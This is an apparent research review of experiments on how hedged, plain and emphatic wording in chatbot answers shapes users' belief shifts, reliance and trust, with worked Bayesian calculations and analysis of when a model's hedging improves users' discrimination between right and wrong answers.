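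One study reports that hesitant wording did not reduce acceptance of wrong answers, but it had too few participants to settle the matter. Nguyen and Do, in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave Vietnamese university students one reading question with four options. The AI argued for a wrong option, either assertively or hesitantly. Seventeen of 49 students (35%) chose that option after the assertive answer, and 12 of 30 (40%) did so after the hesitant one. A rough 95% interval for the effect of hesitation runs from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 27. That range includes both no effect and the falls of 8 and 15 points that hedging produced on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The assertive answer also may not have been a plain one.

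Showing uncertainty in numbers or colours can have quite different effects from expressing it in words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' study, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. The wording stayed the same, but three of the four groups saw a display of the model's uncertainty:

| Display | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Trials with a link click |
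|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 55.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | no significant change |
| A score for each step of the argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 31.8% |
| Shading on individual words | 73.0% | 4.16 | no significant change |

Shading individual words raised agreement significantly. The other two displays left agreement about the same but made people less sure of their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also checked fewer sources, perhaps because they assumed the steps had already been checked. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

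These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, because a display of uncertainty need not express much doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident even when wrong. If most words in an answer have little shading, the display may reassure readers, as a certainty marker might. The three displays also used different graphics and ways of estimating uncertainty, so the level of detail alone may not explain their different effects.

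The experiments on wording moderately support the claim that plain answers move users toward the model's stance more than hedged answers do. Most of that support comes from Kim and colleagues, whose study was preregistered, used realistic answers and varied the hedging at random. The size of the difference remains uncertain, especially for moral questions.

### When support counts as evidence against

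Wu and colleagues' readers moved against the model's stance more often after hedged answers than after plain ones. It is easy to see why a hedged answer would persuade less than a plain one, but less obvious why it would push anyone away. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, helps to show what this would take. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

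new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(this answer | claim is true) / P(this answer | claim is false)

A reader who is 70% sure of a claim has odds of 70/30, or 2.33. Suppose a model gives the claim hedged support, and the reader thinks such an answer is 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 2.8 and the belief to 2.8/3.8, or about 74%, so weak support should move this reader slightly toward the model's stance. The belief falls only if this ratio is below 1. With a ratio of 0.8, the odds drop to 1.87 and the belief to about 65%.

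An answer that supports a claim can have a ratio below 1 if the reader expected stronger support. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) analyse faint praise in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*. If a reference letter for James mentions only his manners and punctuality, the employer infers that the referee had nothing better to report, and the absence of stronger praise counts against James.

A reader could reason about a chatbot in the same way. Suppose the reader expects the model to answer with these invented frequencies:

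| The model's answer | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports it plainly | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Supports it with a hedge | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Opposes it | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

Plain support raises the reader's belief in the claim from 70% to 95%, but hedged support lowers it to 54%, because this model would usually have supported a true claim plainly. If the reader instead thinks the model gives hedged support to 40% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the ratio is 1.33 and hedged support raises the belief to about 76%. Wu and colleagues noticed that models usually answer without hedges, so a hedge may well stand out as a bad sign.

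Experiments show that weak evidence for a claim can lower people's belief in it. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman named this the weak-evidence effect in work that Brown University (2011) announced. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* describes one of their questions, which was whether at least a fifth of US cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some participants first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who didn't read this, although others who saw the sentence on its own rated it as evidence for wider adoption. In another example, from New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), the question was whether Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010, and the weak evidence was a newspaper's endorsement of one Republican candidate.

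Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether the backfire depends on what people expect of the source. In their game, a contestant could see five sticks, each one to nine inches long, and showed one to a judge. The contestant earned a reward if the judge decided that the sticks averaged more than five inches, or less than five in other rounds. A six-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer", but it also suggests that the contestant had nothing longer to show.

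The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to reveal, and then acted as judges. Two thirds of them expected the strongest evidence. After weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had backfired. Among the others, the average was 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations at random, and they acknowledge that the groups may have differed in attention or motivation. Their best model, which used each person's expectations, also fitted the judgments only slightly better than a simpler rival:

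new belief = old belief + η × (strength of evidence − R)

Here η sets how strongly people react, and R is the minimum strength of evidence they find acceptable. Evidence weaker than R lowers belief even if it supports the claim. This rival explanation doesn't assume that people reason about the source's motives. Readers used to plain answers could treat a hedged one as weaker than R.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for chatbots. If readers infer that a persuader has run out of good arguments, hedges should backfire mostly when the model argues for a side, as in Wu and colleagues' opinion task. If readers compare each answer with a minimum standard, hedges could backfire in fact-checking too. Comparing deviation after hedged answers in the two tasks would be a first test, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

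Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, and 102 of 186 said that it had trouble answering, for instance because it found no answer or conflicting ones. Participants who saw impersonal hedges were more likely than those who saw first-person hedges to blame conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%), and less likely to blame the AI's own limitations (7.4% against 20.7%). This could explain why impersonal hedges mainly lowered agreement with the hedged answer, while first-person hedges seemed to make people warier of the AI's other answers. This is still a guess, because participants gave their explanations after the task.

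### Averaging with a doubtful adviser

Readers can also move against the model without treating its answer as evidence against the claim. They may see the answer as a second estimate and settle somewhere between it and their own:

new belief = (1 − w) × own belief + w × model's apparent belief

Here w is the weight of advice. In Duan and colleagues' table of phrases, "it seems" sounds about 59% sure, or roughly 60%. If a reader at 70% gives this estimate a weight of 0.3, the typical value that Love and colleagues mention, the new belief is

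0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 60% = 67%.

The reader has followed the model's estimate, but has moved 3 points against its stance.

Suppose a reader is 70% confident in a claim and a model puts it at 60%. Whether the reader should become less confident depends on how the model reached its figure. If it looked at the same evidence as the reader and found it less convincing, moving down is reasonable. But if it started at 50% and reached 60% using independent evidence, the reader should move up. That evidence multiplies the odds by 60/40 = 1.5, which takes the reader from 70% to about 78%. A chatbot user usually can't tell which case applies.

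The accounts also differ on which readers should move away from the model's stance. The following calculations show this for a model that hedges its support for the claim.

| Reader's first belief | Weak support (ratio 1.2) | Missing stronger support (ratio 0.8) | Averaging with 60% (w = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| 70% | 74% | 65% | 67% |
| 30% | 34% | 26% | 39% |

Only the missing-support account predicts that readers who start at 30% will become surer that the model is wrong. Averaging also predicts that, among readers who agree with the model, the surest will move furthest from its stance. Researchers with Wu and colleagues' data could check for this by plotting the shift after hedged answers against initial belief. They would first need to subtract the shift after plain answers, because readers near the ends of the scale have limited room to move.

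### Hedging as a sign of honesty

Other researchers think users will trust a model more if it admits what it doesn't know. Terranova and colleagues cite recent work by Yona and others, who argue that a model with imperfect knowledge can earn trust if it is honest about its uncertainty. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study of a conversational music recommender in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most, without encouraging overreliance. Nguyen and Do suggest that their students may have taken hesitation for intellectual humility, which would make the AI more persuasive, but their numbers are too small to show this.

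The evidence from single sessions is mixed. Chen and colleagues found less trust after high uncertainty. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the AI's trustworthiness differed little, averaging 3.90 out of 5 with plain answers only, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones. Willingness to use the AI was lower with first-person hedges (2.91, against 3.25 with plain answers only), but not with impersonal ones (3.36). One participant who saw first-person hedges complained that the AI was "very non-committal in its answers".

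Neither experiment fairly tested whether honest hedging makes a model more credible. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random and gave no feedback between questions, so users had no reason to think the AI knew when it might be wrong. In Tenney and colleagues' study, mock witnesses gained credibility from admitting doubt only after people learned of an error. A fair test would run over many questions, reveal the correct answers and compare a model whose hedges match its accuracy with one that hedges at random.

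Trusting a hedged answer more would not necessarily move readers toward the model's stance. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a claim, and the model supports it in hedged wording that sounds 60% sure. If the reader averages the two and gives the model's answer a weight of 0.3, their confidence falls to 81%. If the model's candour leads them to trust it more and raise that weight to 0.5, their confidence falls to 75%, further against the model's stance.

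## Emphatic against plain answers in other studies

Several experiments have found that hedged answers persuade less than plain ones, but few have compared plain answers with emphatic ones. In Wu and colleagues' study, readers moved about 2.4 points less after emphatic answers than after plain ones. Comparing this result with others is hard because studies measure different outcomes. *U-Lens* (2026) lists trust, confidence, reliance, agreement and task performance among the outcomes that earlier work has linked to the wording of uncertainty. These outcomes can differ for the same answer, since a user can find it pushy, rate it poorly and still act on it.

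### Trust and liking

Wu and colleagues write that overconfidence may reduce persuasive impact, and they cite one earlier study, Xu, Song and Lee (2025), as agreeing. That study used Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a board match a one-word clue. Xu, Song and Lee simulated a language model helping with the guesses and assigned 156 people to different levels of expressed uncertainty. High uncertainty corresponds roughly to a hedged answer and low uncertainty to an emphatic one. The medium level, which they describe as "expressed in plain text", did best on every measure, regardless of how accurate the model was.

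The results peak in the middle, but they measure trust, satisfaction and performance in the game, not how far anyone's beliefs moved. Performance is an especially poor measure of persuasion because a good player ignores bad advice. If plain wording had simply made players follow the model more, it should have raised their scores when the advice was good and lowered them when it was worse than their own guesses.

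The size of the peak is also unclear, since the authors' summary gives the ranking of the three levels without averages. If the groups were equal, each had 52 people. Comparing two such groups gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2 / 52) ≈ 0.55

standard deviations. Løhre and colleagues' estimate for going all the way from unsure to sure was 0.18, so a study of this size would usually miss an effect that small.

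People who compare answers side by side also seem to like plain ones best. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined datasets in which human judges had picked the better of two texts. The judges chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with certainty markers, and chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Developers use such choices to train reward models, which score answers so that a language model can learn to write the kind people prefer. One open-source reward model scored answers about capital cities 4.03 on average when they were plain, 0.82 with a certainty marker and −1.86 with a hedge.

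This ranking matches the one in the word game. But a judge may reject "It is undoubtedly Paris" for being wordy and still believe it as much as "It is Paris".

### Reliance when wording is the only clue

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment on reliance with all three kinds of wording. They showed 25 people 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries. For each question, participants saw only the beginning of an answer from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's...", with the answer itself hidden. They then chose either to rely on Marvin or to look up the capital later. Few of them could have known the capitals, so they had little besides the wording on which to base their choice.

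Participants relied on hedged answers 9.5% of the time, plain answers 86.3% of the time and emphatic answers 89.4% of the time. Reliance therefore rose by 77 points from hedged to plain answers and by 3 points from plain to emphatic ones. There are also results for individual phrases, including several that Wu and colleagues used as markers.

| Wording | Relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
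| "I cannot provide a definitive answer, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It is not clear, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
| Plain answers (average) | 86.3% |
| "I can confidently say it's" | 88% |
| "Without a doubt it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I am confident it's" | 100% |

In this list, reliance rises with confidence among the hedges and half-hedges. Above the plain answers it has little room to rise, at most another 13.7 points, and the data are too limited to rank the emphatic phrases. Each of the 25 participants accounts for 4 points, so the difference between "I am certain" and the lower-scoring "Undoubtedly" is three people. "I am confident" got 100% and "I'm confident" got 92%, although they mean the same thing.

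The 3-point lead of emphatic over plain answers is similarly uncertain. If the lead varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess, its standard error would be 10 / √25 = 2 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 7. The experiment is therefore consistent with a plateau or a slight rise, and it can't exclude a very small fall. It also doesn't support Teigen and Juanchich's finding that "I am certain" does worse than "It is certain", since 96% relied on the first-person version and 92% on the other, a difference of one person.

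Zhou and colleagues conclude that people treat plain statements as confident ones. If so, emphatic wording would have little further effect. The data are from late 2023, and people who have since seen more chatbot errors may react differently to both plain and emphatic answers.

How sure a phrase sounds also depends on what else the model has said. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, had 50 people play the same kind of game with two agents. Both agents used moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's", but one otherwise sounded certain and the other doubtful. People relied on the moderate phrases significantly less when they came from the agent that usually sounded certain. By the same logic, a plain answer might sway users less in a conversation full of "undoubtedly". Wu and colleagues' readers saw the three tones equally often, so their results may not apply to a chatbot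 that is always emphatic.

In another experiment in that project, adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by an average of 1.7%. That is over half the difference between plain and emphatic answers in the capitals experiment, which suggests that a small change in manner could easily produce or hide an effect of emphasis.

### Strong words in Claude's arguments

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for right or wrong answers, seems to give better evidence that strong wording persuades. Its 1,242 participants included 888 quiz takers and 354 human persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were assigned to argue for. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI. They chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude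 and 59.9% of the time with a human. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the assigned answer was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words in the chats. Hedges included "maybe" and "probably". Maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", express the top end of a scale. Boosters, such as "deeply", express a high degree. Claude used more maximizers than the humans did, but fewer hedges and boosters.

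They then used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of one thing on another into the parts that seem to pass through measured steps in between. For maximizers it works like this:

1. Estimate how much more densely Claude used maximizers than humans did. The answer was 0.15 on their density scale.
2. Estimate how compliance varies with maximizer density when the type of persuader is held constant. Each unit of density went with 10.4 more points of compliance.
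3. Multiply the two. This gives about 1.5 points of compliance that statistically run through maximizers.

Another version of the analysis included five features of the chats at once.

| Route from Claude to higher compliance | Points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| More words | 4.84 | no |
| More maximizers | 1.41 | yes |
| Fewer boosters | 0.30 | no |
| Fewer hedges | −0.18 | no |
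| More or less positive language | −0.17 | no |
| Everything else | 1.73 | no |
| Total | 7.93 | |

Maximizers account for about 18% of the total here. The estimate for the number of words is more than three times as large, but so imprecise that the true value could be zero. Hedges did not predict compliance, which is surprising given how much they reduced reliance in the capitals experiment. In a chat, though, a persuader who writes "maybe" once may still give several good arguments, so the word is a weaker guide to the whole message.

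These results don't show that adding "completely" to an argument makes it more persuasive. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to Claude or a human, but did not randomly assign the words. A quiz taker who was already starting to agree might have asked "So it's B?" and the persuader might have replied "Absolutely!", in which case the persuasion would have led to the maximizer.

The mix of right and wrong answers could also create a link between maximizers and compliance. By chance, some quiz takers got more questions on which the persuader argued for the right answer, and compliance on those questions was far higher. If persuaders also wrote more emphatically when arguing for the right answer, the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. An experimenter could rule out both possibilities by sending the same message with and without its maximizers.

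Liu and colleagues themselves call the analysis exploratory, note that they counted words without regard to context, and suggest that maximizers may be a proxy for something else in language models' writing. Maximizers also don't always mark certainty. "Definitely" can, but "completely" in "a completely different planet" doesn't indicate how sure the persuader is.

Their follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, adds to the doubt. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, and its lead over human persuaders was not significant (62.6% against 59.3% on the question types common to both studies). The mediation analysis estimates that DeepSeek's maximizers raised compliance by 1.6 points and its boosters by 1.0, while other, unmeasured features lowered it by 4.6. The human comparison group came from the first study, so these figures lack even the partial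 protection of random assignment.

### Information as the real cause

Claude's messages averaged 70 words and the humans' averaged 14, so Claude may simply have given people more reasons. The largest study of persuasion by chatbots, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and randomly varied the instructions that told the model how to persuade.

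In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between all their conditions, and 75% among models that had been through their developers' final training.

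Jones and colleagues compared the effect of a conversation to that of a very plain hint, which read "The correct answer is" followed by the answer. On the last question, where the assistant always argued against a correct answer the participant was confident in, the conversation persuaded 42% of people, and the hint persuaded 17%. This gap of 25 percentage points reflects whatever the conversation added, whether reasons, rapport or the chance to ask questions, and it is far larger than any difference between plain and emphatic wording seen so far.

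Information could also explain why Wu and colleagues' emphatic answers did worse than their plain ones, but only if the emphatic texts contained less of it. Wu and colleagues varied tone and detail separately, so their design distinguishes the effects of tone and information better than Liu and colleagues' or Hackenburg and colleagues' does. If their model did drop a few facts while making the texts emphatic, the loss would hardly matter. At Hackenburg and colleagues' rate of 0.30 points per claim, a fall of 2.4 points would require eight missing claims, and the brief answers had only one key fact to begin with. That rate comes from political conversations and may not hold for short answers, but anyone with the 2,160 texts could count the claims in each tone.

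Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the model's instructions and then counted the claims in its answers. Because they did not randomize the number of claims, other changes caused by the instructions could explain its apparent effect, as with Liu and colleagues' maximizers. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident, which could account for some of the gain attributed to facts.

### Why emphasis might persuade less

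In Wu and colleagues' study, deviation was no more common after emphatic answers than after plain ones. They suggest that a neutral tone persuades "without triggering resistance", but they didn't measure resistance.

Readers might still resist by moving slightly less toward the model than they otherwise would. The fall in belief shift is consistent with this, but also with almost any other explanation. At the end of the study, Wu and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words what had influenced them. Complaints about pushy or overconfident answers would be some evidence of resistance, and coding the 304 short replies would take little work.

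A slightly different explanation is that emphatic wording makes people suspicious. Liu and colleagues cite Friestad and Wright (1994), who theorized that people learn to recognize persuasion tactics and discount arguments that use them. On this account, "without a doubt" makes an answer less persuasive because it sounds like a sales pitch. Liu and colleagues had another language model count repetitive rhetorical features in the chats and found an average of 5.3 for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans. Compliance with humans held steady across questions, but compliance with Claude fell by about 1 percentage point with each question, perhaps because people grew tired of the style.

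The decline looks different when right and wrong arguments are separated. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for wrong answers and by 0.45 when it argued for right ones, and the smaller decline was not significant. General suspicion of Claude's style should have lowered both by similar amounts, as a short calculation shows. Quiz takers working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Someone who ignored Claude completely would therefore choose its answer about 70% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Compared with the actual averages of 88.6% and 45.7%, the most that compliance could drop is

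88.6 − 70.2 = 18.4 points for right answers
45.7 − 29.8 = 15.9 points for wrong answers.

Most of the decline was on wrong answers, even though there was slightly more room for a decline on right ones. People seem to have become better at spotting bad arguments more than they came to distrust the way Claude wrote. This is suggestive at best, because Liu and colleagues didn't directly test the difference between the two declines.

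### Trust after errors

Human advisers who sound sure lose credibility when listeners catch them in a mistake, and an emphatic chatbot might too. Liu and colleagues compared compliance before and after a quiz taker had seen through a wrong argument, which they defined as staying at least 80% confident in the right answer. Compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek, but hardly changed with human persuaders (60.0% and 59.1%).

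Something about the models' errors probably made people trust them less. If people who saw through wrong arguments complied less only because they knew more, compliance should also have dropped among those paired with humans, and it didn't. The models' confident tone may have caused the loss of trust, but they also wrote at greater length and in a more formal style.

Jones and colleagues studied the loss of trust more directly. In their first two experiments, students discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half of the time. On a fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with them. Students saw the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment randomly assigned whether people got this feedback, and left out the assistant that was right half of the time. The table shows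 how often people who talked with the assistant adopted its answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Assistant always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | no | 38% | – | 48% |

(Rates are lower in the third experiment because its last question was one that the student had been confidently right about.)

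People learned to distrust the always-wrong assistant when they got feedback, but without feedback they followed it about as often as the always-right one. Trust started high and fell as people saw evidence of error. In the second experiment, students rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the others, so they had some sense of the difference, but they did not act on it.

This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, since their quiz takers lost trust through their own judgment. The choice of questions probably explains the difference. People answering Liu and colleagues' quiz alone were right 70% of the time, so many of them could recognize a false claim. Jones and colleagues chose puzzles that people got right only about half of the time. For the first four conversations, they also gave each student equal numbers of questions that the student had confidently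 answered right and confidently answered wrong. A student who trusted their own confidence would have misjudged the assistant about half of the time.

Neither study varied the assistant's tone. Zhou and colleagues came closer to doing so in a second part of the capitals experiment, which had 50 rounds with feedback after each one. In one version, Marvin was emphatic only when right and hedged only when wrong. In another, five of its first 20 answers were emphatic but wrong. People relied on emphatic answers 94% of the time in the early rounds of the accurate version, but 81% in the first 20 rounds of the version with errors.

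In the remaining 30 rounds, Marvin's wording matched its accuracy again, but people who had seen the emphatic errors still made the right choice only 86% of the time. People who had seen five hedged correct answers recovered to 98%. Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, but this may also have removed some of the people the errors misled most.

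So emphatic errors reduce trust once people learn of them. We still don't know whether they reduce it more than plain errors do, because Marvin made no plain errors in these rounds. Anyone choosing between "It's Luganville" and "I'm sure it's Luganville" needs that comparison.

Loss of trust after errors is a poor explanation for Wu and colleagues' result. Their readers got no feedback and moved further toward the model's stance as the session went on. Some may have mistaken a correct answer for an error, but Jones and colleagues' results suggest that such doubts have little cumulative effect without feedback.

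### How the tasks differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to once their tasks are compared.

| Study | Reader's own view | What the reader saw | Feedback on errors | Emphatic compared with plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | rated first | answer or argument | none | 2.4 points less belief shift |
| Zhou and colleagues, first part | probably none | wording only | none | 3.1 points more reliance |
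| Zhou and colleagues, later rounds | probably none | answer with wording | every round | no plain answers |
| Liu and colleagues | some knowledge, not rated first | whole conversation | only errors they spotted | more maximizers went with more compliance |

In the capitals experiment, readers had no opinion to defend and no answer to judge, so a surer phrase could only help. Wu and colleagues' readers had just committed themselves to a number, and then saw an answer they could weigh against what they knew. "Undoubtedly" gave them no new reason to believe that answer, and it may backfire for the reasons Teigen and Juanchich offer. If so, emphasis would help persuade people who have nothing else to go on, but would have little effect, or a slightly negative one, on people who do.

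That account fits the direction of all these results, but it was devised after the results were known, and the studies also differ in their participants, models and measures. If having a view of one's own makes emphasis less useful, the penalty for emphasis should be largest among readers with firm views, but Wu and colleagues found larger differences between tones among readers with weak views. This may be partly because readers with firm views start near the ends of the scale and have little room to move.

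A small change to the capitals experiment would test the account properly. Researchers could show everyone Marvin's full answer, ask half of the participants to rate a claim about the capital beforehand, and use both obscure and familiar countries. If emphatic answers persuade more than plain ones for obscure capitals and less for familiar ones, then whether emphasis helps depends on what the reader already knows. If emphatic answers persuade less only among people who gave a rating first, the cause is that they had already taken a position, and emphasis may never reduce persuasion among chatbot users who ask a question without first committing to an answer.

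## Choosing a tone that fits how reliable the answer is

Users gain from a persuasive answer only if it is right. In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, the model was always right, so any tone that was more persuasive also left users better informed. Models in ordinary use make mistakes, and a persuasive tone makes users more likely to believe those too.

### More movement toward right answers

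A good tone should move readers further when the model is right than when it is wrong. In terms of belief shift, the aim is to increase

discrimination = mean shift after right answers − mean shift after wrong answers.

Readers can't use tone to tell right answers from wrong ones if every answer has the same tone. If hedging cuts belief shift by 5 points whether or not the answer is right, hedging every answer doesn't change the difference in belief shift between right and wrong answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give a similar example about calibration in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

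A fixed tone does affect how much good or harm the model does overall. If p is the share of answers that are right, then

movement toward the truth = p × shift after right answers − (1 − p) × shift after wrong answers.

The table applies this to the average shifts that Wu and colleagues found, which were 10.6 points for hedged answers and 15.6 for plain ones. It assumes that wrong answers move readers as far as right ones, but their experiment didn't test this for factual claims.

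| Share of answers that are right | Always hedged | Always plain | Plain when right, hedged when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 30% | −4.2 | −6.2 | −2.7 |

If a developer must choose one tone, plain wording is better for a model that is right more than half the time, and hedged wording is better for one that isn't. Matching the tone to each answer is better than using either tone throughout, but it adds only half a point for a model that is 90% accurate. For a model that is 30% accurate, even perfectly placed hedges leave readers further from the truth than no answer would.

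### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

The puzzle study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* tested the effect of hedging only some answers. It used recorded games in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 picked one of 24 pieces and placed it on a board that the person couldn't see. The 210 participants, all UK adults, read these conversations from the instructing person's point of view. For each move, they chose to accept it, have it undone, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The model had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

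Each participant saw one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people per version:

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
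| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

For the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to 36 wrong moves, about half of the wrong ones, and to no right moves. Compared with the description alone, acceptance of these 36 moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell by about 5 points, which was not significant. Participants told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

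A deployed model doesn't have the correct answers, so the fourth version used the model's own uncertainty to decide when to hedge. In a separate request, the researchers had GPT-4.1 give a probability for each of the 24 pieces, and they added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely across the pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, a precision of 69%. Hedging at random would have done almost as well, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong.

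The misplaced hedges lowered acceptance of the 13 right moves from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the 29 wrong ones fell less, from 57% to 41%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because participants took the missing hedge as reassurance.

Participants discriminated significantly worse with these hedges than with the perfectly placed ones. They also did worse than people who saw only the description, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The fall from 87% to 49% is based on only 13 moves, and the researchers report it without a significance test.

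The finding about the precise description may be the most useful one for developers. This wording cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged, without requiring the model to detect its own errors. People could check the description against their own instruction. A chatbot could similarly give a date, a source or an intermediate step that the user can verify.

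### When imperfect hedging does more harm than good

The puzzle results allow a rough calculation of how precise hedging has to be. A hedge lowered acceptance by 16 points on wrong moves and by 37 points on right ones (the paper's figure before rounding). Across the 42 hedged moves, a participant would on average accept

29 × 0.16 ≈ 4.6 fewer wrong moves
13 × 0.37 ≈ 4.8 fewer right moves.

If accepting a wrong move is as bad as rejecting a right one, these hedges did slightly more harm than good. More generally, let q be the precision and k the cost of accepting a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a right one. Hedging is worthwhile if

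16 × q × k > 37 × (1 − q), or q > 37 / (37 + 16k).

| Cost of accepting an error, compared with losing a right answer | Precision needed |
|---|---|
| half as much | 82% |
| the same | 70% |
| twice as much | 54% |
| five times as much | 32% |

A model that suggests film titles should therefore hedge much less readily than one that suggests drug doses. The same thresholds apply to individual answers. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the model should hedge only answers that are more than 70% likely to be wrong.

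That threshold is high, and it depends heavily on how people react to hedges. In the version with perfectly placed hedges, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 25 points. Using 25 instead of 16 lowers the required precision to 60%. If a hedge reduced acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, the required precision would be 50%. Developers should measure both reductions with their own users and wording before setting a threshold.

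### How well models' wording tracks their accuracy

Models rarely hedge without prompting. When the puzzle researchers replayed the games with newer models, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of instructions and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%, but both used a general hedge less than 1% of the time. If GPT-5.5 had hedged on the half of its placements that it was least sure about, 45% of the hedged placements would have been wrong, compared with 33% of all its placements.

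Terranova and colleagues asked small open models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, to answer questions in words that conveyed their confidence. They then calculated the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.49, an average gap of 49 percentage points. A model that always sounded 50% sure could never have a gap above 50 points. Larger models generally did better, but none of those tested had more than 32 billion parameters, so the study can't show how well the leading commercial models do.

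Liu and Cohan compared the wording of models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with internal confidence (how consistent a model's repeated answers were), not with accuracy. Within a task, internal confidence differed little between confidence markers, with a standard deviation that averaged 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reader would learn little from whether these models wrote "probably" or "possibly". The meaning of a marker also varied by task for GPT-5, since the same marker tended to go with higher internal confidence on tasks where the model was more accurate (a correlation of 0.63).

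Yona and colleagues report that leading models score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a measure of how well their wording matches their internal confidence. On this scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no connection.

Stated percentages can also misrepresent how reliable an answer is. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked recent models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. On a chart-reading quiz, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of 97.9 and got 97.1% right. On harder questions about a collection of financial documents, its average confidence was still about 98, but it got about 82% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident on the quiz, with an average confidence of 89.3 and 97.1% of its answers right.

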